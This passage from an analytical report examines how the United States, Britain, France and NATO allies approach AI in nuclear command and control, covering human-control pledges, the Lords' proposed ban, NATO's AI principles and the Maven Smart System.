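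The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Strategic Command is a large headquarters with ordinary staff work to do, and AI can be "integral" to reading its data without being involved in launch orders. Correll was also speaking to a committee that helps decide his budget, and the Pentagon had told its commands to adopt AI, so he had good reason to present his command as up to date. Scharre and Depp have no such incentive, but like other outsiders they cannot see classified programmes.

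The public evidence mostly supports them. The Northrop software was still in development when the press described it in 2024, and the Defense Innovation Unit's project was a plan in 2026. Neither shows that a learning system now shapes nuclear warnings. The government may well be using more AI than it has disclosed, but the available evidence does not justify claiming that AI is already used throughout American NC3.

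AI can still influence nuclear decisions even if nuclear AI is a low priority. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence analysis and planning, and in a crisis the president's advisers would rely on the same analysts and planners. Kimball quotes John Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that software that merges many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in what leaders see. That could happen even if nobody had decided to put AI into NC3. The 2022 promise covers such analysis if it was critical to informing the president, but officials would first have to recognise that it bore on a nuclear decision.

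### The arguments over law, speed and targeting

Some members of Congress wanted a firmer rule than section 1638. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred federal spending on the launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

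A ban on spending for autonomous launch would have bound a later president who wanted to change the policy, and Congress can enforce a spending limit more easily than a declaration of principle. The ban might also have faced little opposition, since official policy already rules out autonomous launch and only a few strategists outside government have argued for automated retaliation. Its weakness is that it would not have restricted the uses of AI that Strategic Command has asked for, which are warning, analysis and planning.

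Kimball wants legislation that goes further. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and argues that national policies and executive orders change too easily to be reliable. His proposals include physically separating AI that assists with warning from the authority to launch. People already stand between the two in the American system, so this would place little burden on the military today, though it would restrict how engineers could connect the systems later.

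Kimball's proposal on targeting would restrict the military much more. It would forbid the use of AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones after a nuclear war has begun. He fears that a president with minutes to act would receive a menu of responses assembled by an algorithm. Supporters of planning tools could answer that a president limited to prepared plans might have to choose a larger strike than he wanted. The command is interested in planning tools and the Pentagon in limited strikes, and Kimball's rule would stop some of the work that could serve both interests. The existing promise would permit that work as long as people reviewed the results.

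Advocates of adoption also disagree about how large a role AI should have. McGuire would exclude it only from the decision itself, whereas Heritage, a conservative think tank, favours a limited role. Heritage concludes that the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. That conclusion is in tension with Cotton's wish to "accelerate decision-making", although he may have meant something less risky. If software cut a four-minute analysis to one minute, the president could have three more minutes to think, or his advisers could expect an answer three minutes sooner. The outcome depends on the procedures around the software, and neither Cotton's testimony nor the official promises settle it.

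Arms control groups disagree about the benefits. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thinks AI could reduce the danger of false alarms if it proves reliable and supports human judgement. Kimball puts far more weight on the risks. He instead wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to check a warning, with or without AI. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would move in the opposite direction by reinforcing an existing ban on reducing the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level.

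## Britain and France: national control and limited disclosure

The British and French public has much less information about nuclear AI than Americans, who can draw on testimony, draft laws and a few named projects. Britain has promised in writing to keep political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it uses, but has not said whether it uses any. France supports the joint pledge of 2022 but has published even less about how AI might fit into its own forces. Both countries insist on making nuclear decisions alone, and AI complicates this because software and its data often come from abroad.

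### What Britain promised in 2022

The Ministry of Defence promised in its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" (quoted in Saltini 2023, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*). "Strategic systems" is a common British term for the nuclear deterrent. The strategy came out about six weeks before the joint paper with the United States and France.

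The ministry did not rule out AI in those systems or say that it had used any. It worded the promise so that Britain could keep it whether it used no AI or a great deal.

Officials have never defined political control, but one later document comes close. In its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), prepared for the 2026 NPT review conference, the UK Government said that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that this ensures political control. On that reading, the promise applies to the act of authorisation. A machine that could launch without the prime minister would break it, but a program that decided which evidence the prime minister saw would not, even if he or she relied on it completely.

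Britain's promise in the joint paper of July 2022 is broader, since it covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Ministers used the narrower promise when they explained their policy to Parliament in 2024, but they have not withdrawn the broader one.

For weapons in general, the ministry promises "context-appropriate human involvement", which varies with the task. A fast air-defence system at sea might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The nuclear promise does not vary with the task, so it is firmer on authorisation, but the general policy contains much more practical detail. It requires qualified people to exercise judgement throughout a system's life, from testing and operator training to monitoring in use and investigation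 afterwards. The ministry applies this policy to "AI-enabled military systems" as a whole, which on its face includes nuclear warning and communications. In practice, the general policy may restrict software in those areas more than the political-control clause does.

### What a submarine force needs from AI

In the draft national report, the government says that the British submarine on patrol is at several days' notice to fire and that Britain has not targeted its missiles at any state since 1994. It presents both practices as ways to allow more time for a decision.

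With that notice period for firing, a faster warning from AI would help the British government very little. The notice period is a policy, so the government could shorten it in a crisis, but even then the submarine could delay firing.

Modern AI systems would also be difficult to run on a submarine. Crews have no internet access and can receive only a very short weekly message from their families, which they cannot answer, according to the UK Government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a public guide from August 2026. Any model on board would therefore have to run on the boat's own computers, though the guide does not discuss this. Engineers ashore could not easily check it for errors or correct it during a patrol. Narrow tools for sorting sonar contacts or predicting equipment failures would suit these conditions better than a large language model. They would also help the boat stay hidden,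 which its ability to wait depends on.

AI is more likely to influence a British nuclear decision through the information sent to London. Some of that information comes through American systems, including the warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which serves both countries. If the United States used machine learning to merge data from its sensors, a British prime minister might act on the result even though no British official had chosen to use the technology. This is an inference from the shared equipment, since neither government has described such an arrangement.

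The prime minister gives submarine commanders sealed instructions known as letters of last resort. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. One problem is that by the time a commander opens the letter, the human decision in it may be years old and the prime minister who made it may be dead.

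The crew must still establish whether the British state has ceased to function. Hennessy has reported that one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A program could monitor many such signals and estimate the probability that nobody was left in charge. People would still open the safe and fire the missiles, so a minister could fairly say that the program left political control intact. But an error in the program could be as serious as a false missile warning in Washington, because the letter applies only if the government is gone. Nothing on the public record suggests that Britain plans such software. The example does show a weakness in a promise about authorisation, since here the authorisation already exists and its use depends on the information the crew receives.

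### The House of Lords asks for a ban

In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, recommended that the government go much further and lead international efforts to prohibit AI in NC3. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, was mainly about autonomous weapons, but the committee also heard from specialists in nuclear command.

The committee's chairman, Lord Lisvane, set out the reasoning in a debate in April 2024 (Hansard, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). He granted that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources and protect the network from cyberattack, but argued that AI could also encourage an arms race and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. He warned that an attacker might hack the software or corrupt its training data, and that officials might take its output for fact when it had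 found only a statistical correlation. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of the report, repeats this last warning.

Read literally, the proposed ban would cover sensors and communications as well as advice and launch orders. Lisvane sounded more flexible in an interview with Army Technology, a trade publication. He accepted that intelligence gathered with AI might inform political and military decisions at a time of tension, but warned against handing over the decisions themselves. The two positions are consistent only if intelligence gathering lies outside NC3, and that boundary is hard to draw because the same analysis of satellite images could support both a conventional campaign and a nuclear alert. Anyone drafting the ban would have to specify which uses it covered.

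The government replied in February 2024, neither accepting nor openly rejecting the recommendation. It repeated its commitment to human political control, said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar one, and promised to stay in international talks on AI and strategic risk, but did not mention a prohibition. Lisvane told the Lords that ministers had accepted human control but would "not commit to removing AI entirely". He thought the possible consequences were grave enough that Britain should at least lead the effort.

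Ministers did not say why they passed over the ban, but their answers on autonomous weapons suggest possible reasons. They refused to adopt an official definition of such weapons, partly because campaigners would use it as the starting point for a ban on them. They also argued that hostile states would use legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while ignoring the limits themselves. The defence minister in the debate, the Earl of Minto, said that a quick international agreement on autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries". The same logic would lead a government to prefer separate national promises on nuclear weapons to a ban that nobody could verify. Minto did call on every other nuclear state to match the British commitment.

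The argument about adversaries is weaker for Britain's nuclear forces than for its conventional ones. Britain's submarines can wait for days, so keeping AI out of NC3 would sacrifice little speed. A total ban might still be awkward, because Britain would have to apply it to information from American systems too.

Committee members differed in their faith in diplomacy. Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister, shared Lisvane's concern about leaving nuclear weapons to machines, which "can very easily go wrong". But he wanted Britain to ensure human control unilaterally, and he was certain that states would not agree to tighten the laws of war.

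The two sides in this exchange disagree about how much risk to accept. Saltini quotes the ministry's general rule for AI, which is to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. Engineers commonly apply this rule to dangerous equipment, and it allows some risk to remain when removing it would cost too much. Lisvane's appeal to "potentially apocalyptic consequences" implies that no added risk is tolerable in nuclear command. The ministry could answer that the existing systems also carry risks, and that AI might reduce the total risk if it caught a cyberattack. Neither side offered evidence on the size of these risks, and most of the existing evidence is secret.

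The committee also asked for annual figures on defence spending on AI, so that Parliament could scrutinise it, and warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The government answered that AI is usually one component of a larger system, so its cost is as hard to isolate as that of the AI in a smartphone. Minto said that about 250 projects were under way or about to start, that more than £54 million had gone to AI research in the last financial year, and that the figure for activities beyond pure research was probably nearer £400 million. He gave no separate figures for nuclear work. For classified programmes, the ministry offers Parliament information through "appropriate mechanisms". It gave this committee closed briefings, so some members may know more than they can say in public.

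### British statements in 2025 and 2026

The Labour government elected in July 2024 did not give much more detail. It published its Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025, as the Arms Control Association reported. The review called for a rapid move towards autonomy and AI in Britain's conventional forces. On nuclear weapons, it called for sustained investment in the deterrent and recommended that Britain take part in NATO's nuclear mission. But conventional forces protect the nuclear-armed submarines and gather much of the intelligence a prime minister would rely on, so AI adopted for those forces can also affect the deterrent.

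Britain will replace its Vanguard-class submarines with four Dreadnought submarines from the early 2030s, and the government is spending £15 billion on its warhead programme during this Parliament. Engineers will settle much of the new submarines' software before they enter service, so decisions about AI on board may already be under way. The ministry's August 2026 guide describes the submarines' technology as "cutting-edge" without specifying what that includes, and it does not mention AI. The ministry calls the guide a summary, so the omission is only weak evidence that AI plays a small part.

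The draft national report of March 2025 did not mention AI either. The UK government said it was "alert to the risks that new technologies could pose" and cautioned that it had left some subjects for the final version. It published that version, *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), on 26 February 2026. In a written statement to Parliament the same day (Hansard, *Thursday 26th February 2026*, 2026), the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty listed "advances in disruptive technologies" among the developments that had sharpened nuclear risks. He did not mention AI by name or repeat the promise of human control.

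Some people around Parliament wanted a more active policy. At an all-party forum on 24 March 2026, participants heard that Britain could support work on AI and other emerging technologies, in particular to maintain human control over nuclear operations. The summary by British Pugwash (2026), the British branch of an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, also describes Britain's role at the time as chair of the P5 process as an opportunity. Britain started these regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states in 2009.

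That position let London influence the agenda but not the result. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* described a "narrow but real window" for Britain to make the talks more constructive, while noting that the five decide by consensus. France, which was to take over the chair that summer, reported at the close of the conference in May 2026 that all five had committed to start a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks. AI would fit easily into such a dialogue if Paris wanted to raise it, and Britain and France would then have to explain to Russia and China what they mean by human control.

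### France: one person decides

In France the president alone orders the use of nuclear weapons, and under the defence code the chief of the defence staff carries out the order. The code also provides for "government control" of the deterrent, a set of checks meant to ensure that the forces respond to the president's order and to nobody else's. Any software in the chain of command would presumably have to satisfy those checks, so France had a domestic basis for human control well before the 2022 pledge. However, these rules are regulations, which a government can change by decree.

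French doctrine also affects how useful AI could be. Under the principle of strict sufficiency, France keeps only the weapons it needs to inflict damage that any adversary would find unacceptable. It does not try to match a rival's numbers or to destroy a rival's missiles before launch. It therefore has less use for AI that finds mobile launchers and revises target lists hourly than a state that planned such attacks would.

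AI could affect the French arsenal without entering any French command system. Strict sufficiency still requires that French missiles can reach their targets, so if an adversary used AI to improve its air and missile defences, France might conclude that it needed more or better weapons.

A French president's hardest decision would probably come before any large attack. France says it would use nuclear weapons only to defend its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves vague, and it reserves the right to deliver a single nuclear warning strike to make an aggressor stop. To decide whether to order that strike, a president would need to judge what the adversary intended and whether it had misread French resolve. An adviser might well want AI to help with this assessment. But developers could hardly train or test a model to recognise a threat to vital interests, because there are no past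 cases and the president alone decides what those interests are. These points follow from the doctrine, but French officials have not stated them explicitly.

President Emmanuel Macron revised parts of French nuclear policy in a speech in March 2026. *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, calls this the most significant change in French nuclear doctrine since the Cold War. Macron's main announcements were that France would enlarge its arsenal, stop publishing its size, and offer European partners a closer association with French nuclear forces, including exercises. The president alone would still decide whether to use those forces. Without published totals, outsiders will find French nuclear policy harder to follow, and early disclosure about something as sensitive as command software seems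 less likely.

### Why foreign software is a nuclear question for France

France builds its own warheads, missiles, submarines and aircraft so that no other government can stop it from using them. It stays out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group for the same reason. AI makes this independence harder to maintain, because AI systems depend on chips, computing centres, training data and regular updates, and few countries produce all of them.

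If France bought a foreign model to analyse warning data, the supplier could stop updating it during a political quarrel, or the supplier's government could demand information about how France used it. Someone could also have planted a hidden fault during training, which French engineers could not find by reading the model's billions of parameters. Foreign aircraft parts present some of the same dangers, but engineers can take them apart to inspect them.

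Data may be a bigger problem than software. From 2009 to 2011, France flew two small experimental satellites, Spirale, to collect the infrared data that an early-warning system would need, but did not follow them with an operational system. The United States has watched missile launches from space for decades. France would therefore have to train a warning model either on American data, which would compromise its independence and could carry over gaps and assumptions, or on its own much smaller collection, which might make the model less accurate.

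The French government has linked technology and independence in general terms. In the National Strategic Review of July 2025, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN 2025) listed the major shifts that France faces. They include a technological revolution that involves AI and the need for Europeans to rely more on their own strengths. According to the review, France's "tradition of independence" prepares it well for this need.

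In 2025 the French state agreed to buy the supercomputer business of the troubled company Atos, whose machines help to simulate nuclear weapons now that France no longer tests them. The defence ministry has also turned to Mistral, the leading French developer of language models. But in 2024 it chose Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one, to supply a supercomputer for classified AI work. Evidently the ministry will accept some foreign hardware if it controls the site and the data. It is not known whether it would accept foreign hardware in nuclear command on the same terms.

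The French defence ministry's AI policy is mostly about conventional war. The ministry published an AI strategy in 2019 and set up a defence AI agency in 2024. Florence Parly, then defence minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. That principle would exclude an automatic nuclear launch, but it gives less guidance on a system that analyses intelligence for the president.

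The clearest official text on nuclear weapons is the commitment to human control that France made jointly with the United States and Britain. France (2025) recalled this commitment in a national report covering 2022 to 2026, which it wrote for the 2026 conference and submitted more than a year early. In doing so, France confirmed that it still stands by the broader pledge. This is a firmer assurance than the British clause about political control, although France explains less of its thinking on military AI than Britain does.

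### Reading the silence

The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, tried to fill some of the gaps in 2023 with four reviews of what officials and experts in different nuclear states had written. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project. Saltini covered Britain, and Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations covered France. Because Fayet had few official French texts on nuclear AI to work from, much of the evidence on France concerns military AI in general.

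Saltini found that British officials acknowledged the dangers of AI but gave more weight to the advantages it might bring over an adversary. They thought it would be particularly valuable for nuclear-related intelligence and surveillance, and that it could speed up decisions. Their documents lacked detail on any plans for NC3. Few outside experts wrote about the subject, but those who did wrote in more detail and more cautiously than officials. There was much less public debate about AI in nuclear decision-making than about autonomous weapons.

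Those experts did not expect AI to change British NC3 much in the short term. They thought that learning systems were too unpredictable and that conventional rule-based software could handle any further automation the forces needed. The concern about unpredictability dates from 2023 and may be less valid now that models have improved. The point about conventional software does not depend on the state of AI, and it still applies to a submarine force that does not have to respond quickly.

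Saltini concluded that full automation of nuclear decisions was unlikely and that strict human control would continue. That seems right for both Britain and France, since each has concentrated authority in one elected leader and neither has an obvious motive to hand it to a machine. Smaller uses of AI are much harder to assess. The governments may have little AI in their nuclear systems, or they may have some and keep it secret. Officials also may not consider an image classifier or a maintenance program part of nuclear command, and so would not mention it when asked.

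One reasonable argument for secrecy is that an adversary who knew that a particular model helped to judge missile warnings could try to deceive it. Britain also maintains "deliberate ambiguity" about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons, because it believes uncertainty strengthens deterrence. But uncertainty about AI does not obviously deter anyone, and a rival who suspects that British or French missile warning depends on unreliable software may become more nervous in a crisis. Either government could name the functions from which it excludes machine-learning systems without revealing how those functions work.

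The European Leadership Network, summarising Saltini's study, similarly recommends that all five nuclear-weapon states move beyond high-level principles and work out practical norms for AI in NC3. Its suggestions for Britain include more research into interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. That research would help a government decide what to exclude, but nobody outside the government could confirm that it had acted on the findings.

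### Coordination since the Northwood Declaration

Macron and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, agreed to bring their nuclear policies closer together in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025. They said their forces are "independent, but can be coordinated" and set up a steering group of senior officials. According to the British guide, the cooperation will cover nuclear policy, capabilities and operations. It should help the two governments make coordinated decisions and expand joint research.

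Neither the declaration nor the guide's account of it mentions AI, and there is no public evidence that the steering group has discussed it. The subject would be easiest to introduce in research. Under the Teutates Treaty of 2010, the two countries already share information on warhead safety and on certifying that ageing stockpiles still work. Machine learning can speed up scientific simulations, so it could be used in that work without having a role in launch decisions.

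Coordinating decisions would be more delicate. In a crisis the two leaders would want a common view of events, which shared software for combining intelligence might help provide. Such a system is improbable for now, because France would have to trust a tool it did not fully control and Britain might need American permission to supply it with data. Much of Britain's most sensitive nuclear information comes from the United States under a 1958 agreement.

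In the draft national report, Britain says that NATO benefits from having three separate centres of nuclear decision-making because an adversary has to take each of them into account. The separation could also help to catch mistakes, as long as London, Paris and Washington reach their assessments independently. They would lose that check if all three relied on the same AI model or the same training data.

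## NATO and its members without nuclear weapons

NATO publishes policies on military AI and on nuclear weapons, but its main public texts do not connect the two. They also do not repeat the promise of human control that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. The other 29 members therefore rely on assurances from those three governments, although some would fly nuclear missions themselves and others supply intelligence that could influence a nuclear decision.

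### The AI strategy and its principles

Allied defence ministers adopted NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted in a review that NATO had released only a summary. In that summary, the allies promised that the AI they develop or consider for deployment will follow six principles. Lawfulness means complying with national and international law. Responsibility and accountability require appropriate care and "clear human responsibility". Explainability and traceability mean a system should be appropriately understandable and open to review. Reliability requires well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Governability means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Bias mitigation requires active steps against unintended bias in software and data.

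The summary neither mentions nor excludes nuclear weapons. The six principles "apply across all types of AI applications", and the allies accepted them for their national systems as well as for NATO's own. On a literal reading, the United States, Britain and France have agreed to apply them to any AI in their nuclear forces.

The reliability principle's requirement that uses be well defined would matter most for warning and advice. Filtering missile tracks would probably meet it, but advising a leader on an adversary's intentions might not.

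The principles, however, are weaker on human control than the joint pledge of 2022. None of them requires a person to approve an action before the system takes it, and "clear human responsibility" could mean only that an officer answers for the result afterwards. The pledge requires human involvement in every critical action but sets no standard for testing. A nuclear-armed ally that followed both would have to prove that its software worked and keep people in charge of it.

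The principles may not constrain allies much, because several depend on the word "appropriate", which each ally can interpret for itself. In *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan note that the alliance has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards and that its members assess threats and ethics differently. They want NATO to give detailed guidance on each principle. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future capabilities, co-chairs the Data and AI Review Board, which is meant to help put the principles into practice. The command's account of the alliance's AI work, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention any nuclear application.

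NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, mainly because of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. NATO's public summary calls for the alliance to use such tools "as soon as possible" where they apply. It keeps the six principles and adds plans for a network of testing centres across the alliance. It also raises the problem of accountability when people and machines work as a team, which is closely related to automation bias. The summary does not mention nuclear weapons. The full document may contain more, but NATO had not released it when Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) covered the revision.

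### Recent nuclear statements

*U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Planning Group issued a statement on deterrence on 18 June 2026, its first since 2007. The previous statement predates the rise of deep learning. In the new one, NATO (2026) announced that ministers had agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear capabilities and strengthen "its nuclear planning capacity", which could mean more staff, better exercises or new software. The single-paragraph statement mentions neither AI nor human control.

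NATO leaders mentioned both nuclear capabilities and AI in one paragraph of *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, of 8 July 2026. They said the alliance's defence rests on a mix of nuclear, conventional and missile defence capabilities. They also said allies are building a shared "warfighting cloud", a common system for military data and computing, and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not say which forces would use the models. Because the paragraph covers modernisation in general, it is weak evidence of a plan to use AI in nuclear operations.

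NATO lacks a common policy mainly because the weapons belong to three of its members. NATO states on its nuclear policy page that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe, and that British and French forces are independent. NATO cannot promise how a president or prime minister will use software in reaching a decision. France also stays out of the Nuclear Planning Group, so a statement by that group would not commit France, while a summit declaration needs the consent of all 32 members.

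The June statement could have included the promise of human control even though most allies own no nuclear weapons, because those allies do join statements about such weapons. Including it would not have required the three nuclear allies to accept anything new, since all three still supported the promise. Ministers gave no reason for leaving it out and may never have discussed it. A short promise might also have led to questions that the nuclear allies have so far avoided, such as whether it covers the intelligence software NATO now uses.

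### Maven and NATO's other command software

The most important of these programs is the Maven Smart System, which NATO bought from the American company Palantir in March 2025. It brings data from many sources into one picture and lets staff apply AI models, including large language models, to that data. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications agency, lists the system's uses as targeting, planning, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions. NATO bought the system only six months after defining its needs, and the agency called the purchase one of the fastest in the alliance's history.

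Maven serves Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. By custom, the American general in charge also commands US forces in Europe. American regional commands were already heavy users of Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). In a crisis, the general could therefore receive analysis from related software in both roles, and one fault could affect both.

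NATO's Maven Smart System met all of the command's technical requirements on 22 June 2026, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the Maven task force, said NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

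David was describing permission to run the system on a network, so his remark does not show that the system's tasks include nuclear missions, though it could be read that way. The general clearance also may not extend to ATOMAL, NATO's separate security category for atomic information from the United States and Britain. Security clearance mainly concerns whether a system protects secrets rather than whether its models give sound advice.

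Staff can change the models inside Maven, which already supports some from Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. NATO plans to add others. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the alliance built more than 50 applications for Maven in 2025. Being able to change models makes NATO less dependent on one developer, but it also makes the reliability principle harder to apply. Testing one model in an application reveals little about how another would perform there, so staff would have to repeat the tests after each change.

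Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, was more cautious about AI than the announcements. He said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", and he wanted clear limits on how AI supports decisions.

Allied Command Transformation is working on tools that could come closer to political decisions. One project, Political-Military Assisted Decision Making, would continuously compare incoming reports with a structured model of NATO's interests. It is meant to find small signs that together suggest a growing danger, early enough for allies to act to prevent escalation. A second tool, AIDA, answers staff questions on the classified network. It retrieves relevant documents and bases its answers on them, with citations. This makes invented answers less likely and easier to catch, although a reader still has to open the source to check the answer. The command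 expects that later versions will draft documents and that AI agents will eventually help individual officers prepare briefings.

Neither project has a stated nuclear purpose. But if the Nuclear Planning Group had to consider a strike, its members would want to know what Russia was doing and why, and these tools are meant to help answer that kind of question. Ministers could therefore take part in a nuclear consultation without knowing that software had selected the reports behind their briefing. This is an inference from the tools' general purpose, and no public source describes such a case.

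### AI in nuclear-sharing missions

All five likely hosts of American bombs have aircraft that can deliver them, although Turkey has only a reserve role, according to Flatoff. Planners would have to find these aircraft a route past air defences, arrange refuelling and escorts, and time the mission so that other allied operations did not interfere. Software that tested thousands of routes against the latest positions of Russian radars could help the crews survive. It could also make ordinary errors, such as treating a radar as destroyed because it was missing from the last image.

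It is not publicly known whether allies use AI for this planning. NATO has confirmed that Maven supports planning in general and has said it wants more capacity for nuclear planning. The two could plausibly be connected, but neither statement establishes that they are. Planners would normally have time to check a proposed route, but they would have far less if Russian missiles were already hitting the airfields.

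AI is more likely to be used first in protecting the missions, since most of that work is conventional. Allies without a nuclear role can help by escorting the bombers or attacking air defences, and they would use the same sensors and software as in any other air operation. *Nuclear Deterrence in Shifting Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture*, a paper by Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a London defence institute, notes that NATO's ability to suppress air defences depends critically on American equipment. Software to guard the bases, for example by detecting drones or intruders, would raise fewer difficulties because an error there would not lead anyone to suspect a nuclear strike.

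Dolzikova also recommends that allies plan conventional and nuclear operations more closely together, to make it harder for Russia to believe that it could control the escalation of a limited attack. If allies did so, nuclear planners would need much of the same information as conventional planners, and it would be harder to keep Maven's output out of nuclear work. She does not discuss this side effect in her recommendations.

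AI used by allies without nuclear weapons could also affect nuclear decisions through shared intelligence. Norway, for example, watches the waters near the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases many of its nuclear-armed submarines. If an AI model helped to classify Norwegian sonar or satellite data, its output could reach Washington through NATO and affect American judgements about Russian preparations. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* urges leaders of nuclear-armed states to examine such supporting sensors and conventional platforms along with the command system. An American review would miss an ally's software unless the ally agreed to take part.

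Allies do have one practical means of control, which is to restrict what others do with the intelligence they give NATO. NATO is building such rules into Maven, according to AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. The software could then enforce a label such as "not for targeting", which NATO now relies on staff to respect. In principle, an ally could also bar its data from nuclear planning, though none is publicly known to have done so. Such a label would work better on an image than on a conclusion. If a language model summarised 20 reports, one of them restricted, the restricted information could end up in an unlabelled document.

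### Britain's F-35A aircraft

Britain plans to join the sharing mission as well. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy 12 American-built F-35A fighters, which can carry American nuclear bombs. Britain's own nuclear weapons would stay on submarines. An F-35A mission would need the same approvals as any other nuclear-sharing mission.

Britain would have more use for AI in planning nuclear missions for the fighters than for its submarines, because a fighter takes off from a known airfield and has to fly past defences that may have moved that day. The Ministry of Defence would therefore have reason to want fast planning tools for the fighters, even if it saw no need for them for its submarines.

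The ministry's 2022 promise of human political control concerns British nuclear weapons, so, read literally, it would not cover the American bombs in the plan. The gap is small in practice, because the prime minister would still have to authorise the mission and the three allies' joint pledge covers the American decision. Neither promise specifies how far British officers may rely on software when they plan the flight.

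### What the non-nuclear allies want

The Dutch government has set out its position as a host country in unusual detail. In an April 2026 letter to parliament, *Nucleaire ontwapening en non-proliferatie* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the foreign minister wrote that credible nuclear deterrence by NATO was essential to the Netherlands and that the Dutch nuclear task contributed to it. The minister rejected disarmament by NATO alone, arguing that it would not make the country safer, and wanted close coordination so that the alliance could act with unity and credibility on deterrence.

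In the same letter, the minister presented AI as a danger, listing it with cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons as technologies that might affect nuclear command structures, decision-making and strategic stability. He described reducing nuclear risk as a goal in its own right, no longer merely an addition to disarmament. He proposed talks about nuclear doctrine and better communication in crises. He did not propose a rule on AI or ask the three nuclear allies to explain what AI they use.

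Dutch policy on military AI has been more ambitious, but largely separate from the country's nuclear policy. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit and, with South Korea, introduced a UN resolution on military AI in 2024. The government's report to parliament on this work, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), covers the summits, autonomous weapons and the country's need to keep up with larger powers. It describes the Seoul Blueprint but doesn't mention the paragraph on nuclear weapons. In an August 2026 speech, *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, the junior minister Boswijk (2026) said that "we have to keep human beings in the loop", but he was speaking of military AI in general. He also praised a Ukrainian operation that retook a position using only robots and drones, because such methods could keep Dutch soldiers out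 of trenches.

Germany, another host, has emphasised how AI could help arms control. At the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Germany (2026) said that AI and quantum technology "undoubtedly pose risks" but argued that they could also improve the monitoring of future agreements. It has set up an expert panel on verifying disarmament. If machine learning helped inspectors find undeclared missiles in satellite images, for example, governments might accept limits that they now consider impossible to check. The same software would also help an attacker find missiles, so its benefit depends on who uses it and why.

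German officials have also addressed the risk to nuclear command. In 2024, the country's deputy commissioner for disarmament opened a discussion of AI and nuclear decision-making that the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH held alongside a treaty meeting, according to the institute's report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Germany pursues the subject through the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons that promotes practical steps towards disarmament. The European Leadership Network's *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty* criticises this approach for being technical and appearing to accept the existing nuclear order. A German official could reply that a country under American protection cannot easily campaign against that order, and that a technical measure might at least win American support.

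Publicly, Poland's priority is a larger role in deterrence. Its deputy defence minister, Pawel Zalewski, said in 2026 that talks with Washington were meant to let Poland "play an important role". Lithuania confirmed similar talks. The Financial Times had reported that American officials were discussing basing nuclear-capable aircraft in more European countries, though the Dutch government told its parliament it knew of no concrete proposal. Any new host would add aircraft, bases and software to the nuclear mission. These statements are about where forces should go and do not show what Poland thinks about AI in nuclear command.

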